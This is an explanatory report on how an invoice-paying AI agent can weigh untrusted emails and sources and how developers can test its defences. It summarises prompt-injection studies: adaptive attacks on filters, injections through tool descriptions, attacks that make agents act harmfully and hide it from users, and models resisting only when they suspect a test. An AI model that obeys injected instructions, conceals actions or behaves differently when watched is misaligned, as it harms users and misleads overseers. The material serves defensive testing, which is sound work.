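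Fraudsters can adapt to an agent's policy for handling emails, so choosing that policy is part of a game rather than an isolated decision about one email. Suppose the agent judges each email on its merits and one convincing fake in 1,000 gets a £50,000 payment. Each fake is then worth £50 on average to its sender, who profits if it costs less than that to produce. If the agent can never change a payee because of an email, the fakes are worth nothing.

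*Shannon meets Myerson* (2020) gives an example of how a receiver can learn more from a source by committing to how it will interpret reports. A sender sees 0, 1 or 2 and gains by reporting 0 as 1. A receiver who believes every report can count on recovering only one of the three values. If the receiver commits to treating a report of 1 as 2, the sender can no longer get the response it wanted by lying about 0, and the receiver recovers more than one value.

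The economist Thomas Schelling saw similar advantages in being unable to respond. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* reproduces passages in which he notes that a firm can't hear debtors' pleas or threats if it hands their debts to a collection agency, and that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim.

Commitment also helps against promises that are easy to inflate. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* discusses "Pascal's mugging", an offer of an enormous reward that could be a real opportunity or a scam. If a stranger asks for £100 and promises £1 billion, even a one-in-a-million chance of honesty makes the offer worth £1,000 in expectation. If the agent were more sceptical, the stranger would promise more. Ignoring unverifiable promises above a fixed size is safer, though the agent would occasionally miss a real opportunity.

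A commitment deters only attackers who know about it. Someone who sends the same email to a million companies won't check each one's policy, but the policy still protects the payment. Attackers can exploit even a cautious response. If every email about bank details triggers a £20 call, 1,000 fake emails cost the company £20,000. Since one call settles the matter for one supplier, the agent should make at most one call per supplier for each invoice.

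### BaRe-Mem's rule for consulting advisers

Feng and colleagues built the option of ignoring advice into BaRe-Mem, their record of how reliable each adviser is on each type of question. The model that has to answer reads the question and each adviser's proposed answer. BaRe-Mem takes numbers from the model's internal activity that represent the question and the answer. It then uses Bayesian linear regression to relate these numbers, and the adviser's identity, to past outcomes, scored +1 for right and −1 for wrong. For a new answer, this gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty v, and the estimated reliability is

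p = Φ(μ / √(1 + v))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Without any history, μ is 0 and p is 50%. A predicted score of 0.6 gives a reliability of 69% if v is 0.44, and 73% if v is 0.

BaRe-Mem uses these estimates to reduce the attention that the model pays to less reliable advisers. The reduction is relative to the best adviser, who keeps full weight even if all of them are bad. A separate rule therefore decides whether to consult anyone. Let T be the highest reliability among the advisers, κ the model's accuracy alone, ρ its accuracy with trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses when the advice is unreliable. Its expected accuracy with advice is

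Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

If ρ is greater than κ and δ is positive, this is at least κ when T reaches the threshold

T\* = δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

Suppose the model is right 65% of the time alone and 85% with good advice, and bad advice lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Then the threshold for consulting, T\*, is 0.20/0.40, or 50%. A model that is right 75% of the time alone gains only 10 points from good advice, so its threshold is 67%. If both good and bad advice make the model less accurate than it is alone, it should never consult.

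The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the harder of two groups of tasks, which included science questions and complex reasoning. The researchers replaced a growing share of the advice with wrong answers.

| Misleading advice | Alone | Advice without reweighting | Reweighting only | BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 90% |
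| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 75% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 61% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 54.7% | 68.6% | 21% |

When three-quarters or more of the advice was misleading, reweighting advisers left the model less accurate than working alone. When all of it was misleading, reweighting had this effect on all six models tested, while BaRe-Mem stayed 1.5 to 2.8 points above working alone. With no planted errors, however, ignoring every adviser would have lost 9.6 points (top row).

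BaRe-Mem needs verified outcomes, but not many. Recording them for under 1% of questions, or about 170, already gave clear gains.

Because T depends only on the most trusted adviser, one adviser with a good record is enough to make the model consult, which an attacker could exploit. The model also overestimates how reliable very bad advisers are. When all of the advice was misleading, advisers were almost never right, but their estimated reliability stayed around 20%. Feng and colleagues trace this to the formula, which gives 16% when the predicted score is −1 and v is 0. If T\* is lower than that, the model may keep consulting advisers who are always wrong, although a threshold that low usually means bad advice does little damage.

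### Paying for independent verification

In BaRe-Mem, a model that doesn't use advice relies on its own reasoning, which can't produce a supplier's account number. The agent can instead spend resources on a check that the source doesn't control.

If a check costs £20 and £50,000 is at risk, an agent should verify the new account before paying it unless the chance of fraud is below 20/50,000, or 0.04%. If it starts with a 2% chance that the change is real, it needs a likelihood ratio of about 122,000 to be that confident. The ratio can't exceed 1/q, where q is the share of senders who are hostile, so one sender's word is enough only if fewer than 1 sender in 122,000 is hostile. In practice, the agent should always call before it pays a new account.

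The agent now has two thresholds. It pays the old account if a real change is less than 4% likely, pays the new one if a real change is more than 99.96% likely, and calls in between. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) shows that the best policies for combining an unreliable check that uses few resources with a reliable one that uses many also have two thresholds.

Real checks can be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, analyse an agent that can act on a stored memory, check it first or decline to act. Suppose a remembered account number has a 1% chance of being wrong, declining to pay costs £500, and a £20 check gives the right answer 99% of the time. Their formulas give these results:

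| Loss if the number is wrong | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about £3,000 | Pay without checking |
| £3,000 to about £4.7 million | Check, and pay if the check confirms the number |
| Above about £4.7 million | Decline without checking |

Above £4.7 million, the check isn't worth making, because a number that passed it would still have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The agent needs a better check or a person's decision.

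Wang and colleagues built a system that chooses its checks by their expected effect on the decision. In one set of tests, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. It also allowed more actions to go ahead, and neither policy approved a harmful one. But these tests concerned outdated memories. An agent facing an attacker should judge a check by how often it works when someone is trying to defeat it. Calling a phone number given in the email being checked is therefore worthless, however reliable phone calls usually are.

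Agents can also check too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) found that 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests that models bought in one set of scenarios would have had no value even if they had been free. But calculating the value of one check at a time can lead an agent to check too little, because two checks may be useful together even when neither could change the decision alone. It also ignores what the result reveals about the source for future decisions.

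### What caution costs

An agent that distrusts its sources too much is slow to accept true corrections. If it starts out giving a change a 2% chance of being real and thinks 1 sender in 10 is hostile, it needs four independent confirmations to become 95% sure. It needs twelve if it thinks half of all senders are hostile, and no number is enough if it ignores them all.

Attackers can also exploit an agent's caution to make it reject honest sources. A fraudster could send obviously fake messages in a supplier's name until the agent blocks the supplier, and an injection posted on an honest page could make the agent discard that page. The agent should distrust only what the attacker demonstrably controlled, such as one email address or the comments on a page. It should also reconsider blocks after a time, because otherwise a single easily made fake could make it ignore an honest source permanently.

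An agent can become dogmatic even without an attacker. A source can lose most of the agent's trust by making one surprising but true claim, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. If the agent ignores every source it trusts less than 50%, it may then ignore this source and any further evidence the source has for the claim.

### Choosing a policy

The table matches conditions to policies. Several conditions may hold at once, in which case the agent can combine the policies.

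| Condition | Policy | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understands how honest and hostile sources report | Discount | Treat the sender's yes as raising 2% to 12% |
| The text could give the model instructions | Quarantine, then discount the answer | Let an isolated reader answer yes or no |
| A check costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent | Verify | Call the number already on file |
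| No possible report would change the action, or reading costs more than it could save | Ignore | Skip the question if a late payment costs only £100 |
| The model of the source may be badly wrong, and no check is available | Ignore for this decision, but keep the report | Disregard ten pages of unknown origin |
| An attacker gains from the agent's predictable response | Commit in advance to ignoring | Never change a payee because of an email |
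| Even a successful check would leave too much risk | Decline, or ask a person | Refer a multi-million-pound payment |

Fixed rules like these can block honest requests along with fraudulent ones, as the strict payment policy in FIDES did. Attackers can also look for gaps in the rules. An agent that never accepts new bank details by email might still accept a new phone number that way. A fraudster could change the number on file, later ask for payments to go to a new account, and then answer when the agent calls to confirm. The rule therefore has to protect contact details as well.

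Judging each case separately handles unusual honest requests better than a fixed rule does, but the model making the judgement may have to read the hostile text. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of fooling the agent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds. An agent that reconsiders its policy for every email also can't credibly commit to ignoring any of them.

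Judgement works well for deciding what to believe and whether a check is worthwhile, since most mistakes there lose £20 or cause a short delay. Fixed rules are better for deciding which sources can trigger a payment or change a supplier's record. Some honest suppliers will need an exception, and whoever grants it should first confirm the request through a channel not given in the email.

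## How to test each policy and what tests have found

A developer can test whether an agent discounts a source correctly by measuring how far the source's report moves the agent's belief. To test a quarantine, the developer can check whether the report changes anything else. To test a decision to ignore a source, the developer can compare the agent's results with and without that source.

### Comparing an agent with Bayes' rule

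In a test of discounting, the tester gives the agent a starting probability, a source's record and a report, then compares the agent's new probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives. Huang and colleagues calculated the Bayesian probabilities for their relay tests from records written into the prompt. If a source has been right c times and wrong w times, and the agent starts with a uniform prior on its accuracy, its next report has a likelihood ratio of (c + 1)/(w + 1). The table shows the correct probability of a claim after the source supports it.

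| Source's record | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 2% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 right, 1 wrong | 10 | 17% | 91% | 99% |
| 8 right, 2 wrong | 3 | 6% | 75% | 96% |
| 5 right, 5 wrong | 1 | 2% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 right, 8 wrong | 1/3 | 0.7% | 25% | 75% |

Only the source changes down each column, and only the prior changes along each row. An agent that gives similar answers down a column is neglecting the source. If its answers are accurate when the prior is 50% but far too high when the prior is 2%, it is neglecting the prior. The tester should also swap the claim for an equally likely one, such as a change of office instead of a change of bank. The answer should stay the same unless the source's record differs between the two subjects.

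The tester has to set the starting probability because the correct answer depends on it, which is why *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) fixes it externally. The starting probability should also leave room for the evidence to change it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that if a model's reported probability is already 100%, supporting evidence can't raise it, so the test can't show whether the evidence had any influence.

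*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a check that works even when nobody knows the likelihoods. A rational agent's beliefs after each possible report, weighted by how likely each report is, must average out to its starting belief, as the judge's did in the prosecutor example. In the invoice example with 1 sender in 10 hostile, the sender says yes 16% of the time, which raises the probability of a real change to 12%, and no 84% of the time, which lowers it to 0.1%. The average is the original 2%. If an agent jumped to 47% after each yes, its average would be nearly 8%, which would show that it was overreacting. This check needs a realistic mix of reports, because even a perfect agent's average would rise if the tester sent only fraudulent yeses.

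The tester should record what the agent does as well as the probability it states. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models play games with hidden information, including a version of poker. They trained simple classifiers to estimate the hidden information from the models' internal activity, and these estimates were usually more accurate than what the models said when asked. Choosing the best action for those estimates would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games. So an agent could state the right probability that a change is real and still pay the wrong account.

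### How models weigh named sources

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models update their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Their benchmark, Learn2Discern, covered 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials. In each trial, a model answered a numerical question, such as what Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils was in 1984. The researchers then told it that a named news site had given a particular figure, and asked again. That figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They chose 132 sites so that reliability and popularity varied separately, and took reliability scores from a composite of existing ratings.

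| Measure | Chance | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between size of update and source's reliability | 0 | 0.02 (Qwen2.5-14B) | 0.06 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1) |
| Larger update for the more reliable of two sources | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Correlation between size of update and how much closer the claim was to the truth than the model's first answer | 0 | −0.25 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.22 (GPT-5) |
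| Kept a correct answer when told a false one | 50% | 53% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 92% (GPT-5) |

The second row compares trials that had the same question and the same type of error, so differences between questions can't explain the weak result. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, but both overall correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Larger and newer models were better at recognising true figures and keeping correct answers, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

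When a model's first answer was wrong, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% versus 21.3% of all trials). In another 8.2% of trials, it abandoned a correct answer.

The models might have misjudged the sources, or judged them well but not used that judgement. To separate these explanations, the researchers had models rate each site's reliability before updating. The models' ratings correlated with the real scores at 0.41, so they knew something about the sites. Their updates correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so they only partly used this knowledge. An agent could avoid the second problem by having the model rate the source and ordinary software calculate the update, but it would still make mistakes about which sources are reliable.

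The models had only the user's word that the site had given the figure, so the researchers tested whether this explained the results. They either told GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini that a web search had verified the quotation or presented it as retrieved text. Neither change made a clear difference.

A stronger objection is that a news site's general rating may be weak evidence of whether it has a particular statistic right. If so, even an ideal agent's correlation would be well below 1, and Ashkinaze and colleagues don't calculate what it should have been. All 13 models also date from 2025 or earlier.

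### Sources described in the prompt

Newer models respond to a source's reliability when the prompt describes it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied the claim's source. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose.

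*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the kind they tested is mostly ordinary updating in which the model gives the user's word too much weight. The user's claim had about as much effect when the researchers told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, which counts against the common explanation that models agree to win approval.

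An attacker can write "this source has been correct on 95% of previous questions", and the experiment didn't test whether models discount a track record that a source claims for itself. A tester should therefore put the record in the developer's trusted instructions in some runs and in the source's own text in others, where it should count for little. In a related result, most models were nearly as likely to adopt an answer when a user merely said that a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool really had. This is worrying for agents that take messages from outsiders.

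The researchers also measured how often models changed their answers when half the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from a credible source. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the credible source's wrong suggestions. Opus 5 accepted fewer of these, but it must have rejected at least 46% of the credible source's correct suggestions, even if it never accepted a wrong one. Instructions that made the models defer less to the user also made them update less on credible sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

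In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions without an agreed answer, such as whether an action was moral. They asked each model for four probabilities: its prior belief in a claim, the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim was true, the probability of that evidence if the claim was false, and its belief in the claim after seeing the evidence. They used Bayes' rule to calculate from the first three what the fourth should have been. When they asked for each probability directly, without mentioning anyone's opinion, the typical error in the fourth ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral-7B.

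The researchers also added an opinion to the prompt, attributed either to a named third person or to the user. An opinion can be real evidence, so the difference between these two versions is a better measure of sycophancy than the total effect of adding the user's opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, attributing the opinion to the user instead of the third person added 0.07 to the log-odds, enough to move a belief from 50% to 52%. For the smallest Llama model, it added 1.16, enough to move a belief from 50% to 76%.

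An average error can hide this effect. When the user gave an opinion, GPT-4o-mini's overall error fell by about 1 percentage point, although it rose by about 10 points where the model had already updated too far and fell by about 10 where it had not updated far enough. Testers should therefore report overreaction and underreaction separately.

BASIL's method checks only that a model's beliefs are consistent with each other. An agent that had never considered fraud might give the invoice email a likelihood ratio of 90, move from 2% to 65%, and get a perfect score. Testing an agent against adversaries requires comparing its beliefs with correct answers that take adversaries into account.

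### Testing a quarantine

To check a quarantine, a tester can run the same task twice and change only the untrusted text. Suppose two emails both ask for a change of bank details, but one is polite and the other contains a page of instructions. When asked whether each email requests the change, the isolated reader should answer yes both times, and the planner should do the same thing in each run. Any difference is a leak, even if it does no harm. Security researchers call the absence of such leaks *non-interference*.

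A language model's output can vary by chance, so the tester should either turn off the randomness or compare how often each action occurs over many runs. The tester should also compare error messages and how many times the reader retried, because the planner might see those too. If the two emails produce different permitted answers, the tester can replace the second answer with the first and check whether any other difference remains.

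Tests should also put hostile text in every channel an attacker could use. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical injections either in a tool's output or in its description, the text that tells the model what the tool does. They tested 13 models, and in 35 of the 78 possible pairs, which model was safer depended on where the injection was. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% of the time through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. For the median model, though, testing only outputs would have understated the higher of the two rates by just 1.4 percentage points.

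### Measuring attacks and completed tasks together

AgentDojo combines ordinary user tasks with goals an attacker might have. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 combinations: 560 in office work, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in Slack. The benchmark measures how often agents complete the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Software checks what the agent changed, such as who received a payment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this separates real actions from hallucinated ones.

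An agent that does nothing will resist every attack. In trials for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, to measure its resistance to attacks instead of its reluctance to act.

AgentDojo's original attacks no longer reveal much about the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) says that fixed benchmarks of this kind have been saturated since autumn 2025 and that recent models have nearly saturated Gray Swan's competition attacks too. The low rates of successful injection in developers' system cards are consistent with this.

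*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced AgentDojo's fixed attack with a language model that rewrites its injection up to six times. The model's only feedback is each version's success rate. The table shows attack success rates against four defences for an agent that uses GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters tool outputs | 0.0% | 28.0% |
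| ProtectAI | Filters tool outputs | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters tool outputs | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The defences also reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut it by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. DRIFT cut the completion rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Without any defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so a test with that attack would make any defence on that model look effective.

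The results also depended on how specific the user's request was. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the whole action, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. A test of the invoice agent should therefore include vague requests such as "deal with today's emails".

Tests also need realistic attack goals. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared injected instructions to do something unrelated to the task with instructions to produce a plausible but wrong result, such as announcing a 10 a.m. workshop for 11 a.m. All seven models were more vulnerable to the plausible attacks. Within three attempts, 3.2% of the unrelated attacks and 36.7% of the plausible ones succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist injections. For the invoice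 agent, a plausible attack would be an instruction to change only the account number.

An agent's final message may not reveal that it took a harmful action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew the conversation up to the point of attack, which a real attacker seldom would.

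### Testing whether ignoring a source helps

To test a decision to ignore a source, a tester can run each task with and without the source, then compare both results with the correct outcome.

| | Right without the source | Wrong without the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the source** | No difference | Ignoring loses a true correction |
| **Wrong with the source** | Ignoring avoids harm | No difference |

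A test made up only of attacks contains no true corrections for the agent to miss, so it will always favour ignoring the source. In the invoice example, ignoring the sender's answer would avoid 161 phone calls per 1,000 invoices, saving about £3,200. But it would also miss 19 real changes, costing about £9,500 in late payments, for a net loss of about £6,300.

The tester should add a third run that includes the text and an instruction to ignore it. If the result differs from the run without the text, the agent isn't ignoring it. This failure is plausible, because Schuster and colleagues' models were still swayed by repeated text after being told to disregard the repetition.

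Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured harm and correction separately, using 17,055 runs of multiple-choice questions with ten models. If a model's first answer was right, they suggested a wrong one. If it was wrong, they suggested the right one. Their *selectivity* score is the percentage of correct suggestions that a model accepted minus the percentage of wrong ones that made it give up a correct answer. Here are five of the ten models:

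| Model | Accepted a correct suggestion | Gave up a correct answer | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.6% | 3.9% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 35.8% | 49.9% | −14.1 |

These models are old or small, but the scoring method is useful. Selectivity weights right and wrong suggestions equally, whereas an agent may receive many more wrong ones. If half of 100 suggestions are right, Claude 3.5 Haiku does better, gaining 50 correct answers and losing 24, while GPT-4o-mini gains 16 and loses 2. If only ten are right, Claude 3.5 Haiku gains 10 and loses 43, while GPT-4o-mini roughly breaks even. A tester therefore has to estimate how often a source is hostile before choosing between a model that readily accepts suggestions and one that usually rejects them.

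### How many attempts a low rate needs

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest success rate compatible with no successes at 95% confidence. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true rate is probably below 1%. If one succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

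| Claim about the attack success rate | Attempts needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Comparing two agents can take even more attempts. A tester needs about 2,300 attempts on each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 1%.

The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. If 300 attempts are ten attacks with 30 minor rewordings each, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent results. The upper limit is 26% instead of 1%.

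Even a large number of independent attempts reveals little about an attacker who adapts, because the upper limit they place on the success rate applies only to attacks like those tested. Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests covered banking, Slack and travel, with a total of 389 combinations of user task and attack. The fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard, which would suggest a success rate below 0.8%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28% of the time.

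More attempts by skilled people may not find every successful attack either. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. The variety of attacks also matters. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker concentrated on one technique. A useful report therefore states how many attempts the attacker had, what the attacker knew and how many methods the attacker used.

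### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if its situation looks like a test. Invented company names, empty inboxes, reserved web addresses and formatting can all reveal a test. The formatting of Zhao and colleagues' planted search results did so at first.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test attacks as tests and resists all of those, but obeys 5% of the rest. The measured attack success rate is 1%. If the model never mistakes attacks in real emails for tests, the rate in use will be 5%. Running more of the same tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

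The effect could also go the other way, if a model takes more risks because it believes no real money is involved. Some suspicion is useful, since a model that refuses to act on an email because it looks like a planted attack may refuse a real attack for the same reason. The tester needs to know whether the attack itself or its artificial surroundings made the model suspicious.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a tester can run the same attack in an obviously artificial inbox and in a copy of a real one with the names and numbers changed. If the results differ, the more realistic inbox is the better guide. The tester can also vary only what the model is told about who will see its answer, as Shapira and colleagues did with their private grader. It also helps to report separately the runs in which the model mentioned a test, although a model may suspect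 one without mentioning it.

Software that blocks a payment to an untrusted account works the same way whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. Tests of the software's rules are therefore more dependable than tests of how cautiously the model acts.

### A test plan for the invoice agent

The developer of the invoice agent could run these tests in a copy of the company's systems, with payments disabled:

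1. **Beliefs.** Use the four source records and three starting probabilities from the first table, with both a yes and a no from the source. That makes 24 combinations. With 20 wordings of each, the test takes 480 runs. Check the agent's probabilities and whether it calls the supplier when the correct probability is between 4% and 99.96%.
2. **Copies.** Give the agent one to ten pages that support the new account number, in some runs with a shared origin and in others with separate ones. Its belief should rise much less when the pages share an origin.
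3. **Quarantine.** Run 300 pairs of tasks that differ only in the untrusted text. Put that text in emails, attached invoices, web pages, tool descriptions and stored notes. The planner's actions should match within each pair.
4. **Adaptive attacks.** Give skilled attackers a full description of the defences and a fixed number of attempts. Count a payment to the wrong account as a success, but also a changed phone number, a cancelled call or a false summary sent to an employee.
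5. **Memory.** Let the agent read a hostile page in one session and give it the invoice in a later one. Then tell it that the page was fraudulent and check which beliefs it withdraws.
6. **Ignoring.** Replay past invoices with and without each source. Only about 20 in 1,000 follow a real change, so include 200 that do and weight the results back to 2%.

The developer should mix in honest invoices throughout to measure how many the agent pays correctly and on time. The developer should also reserve some attacks and invoices for the final test, without using them to improve the agent. A new model or tool is a reason to run the tests again.

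Test results can be weighed against the costs in the invoice example. If none of 300 varied attacks gets a payment sent to the wrong account, the success rate for similar attacks is probably below 1%. If 1 email in 100 is an attack, up to 1 invoice in 10,000 could still end in a £50,000 loss, or £5 per invoice. Reading the sender's answer saves only about £6. If 3,000 attacks all fail, the possible loss falls to 50p per invoice.

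If an attack succeeds, the developer shouldn't simply average it into the rate, because the attacker could send the same email to every company that uses the agent. The developer should fix the weakness, then test the agent again with new attacks.
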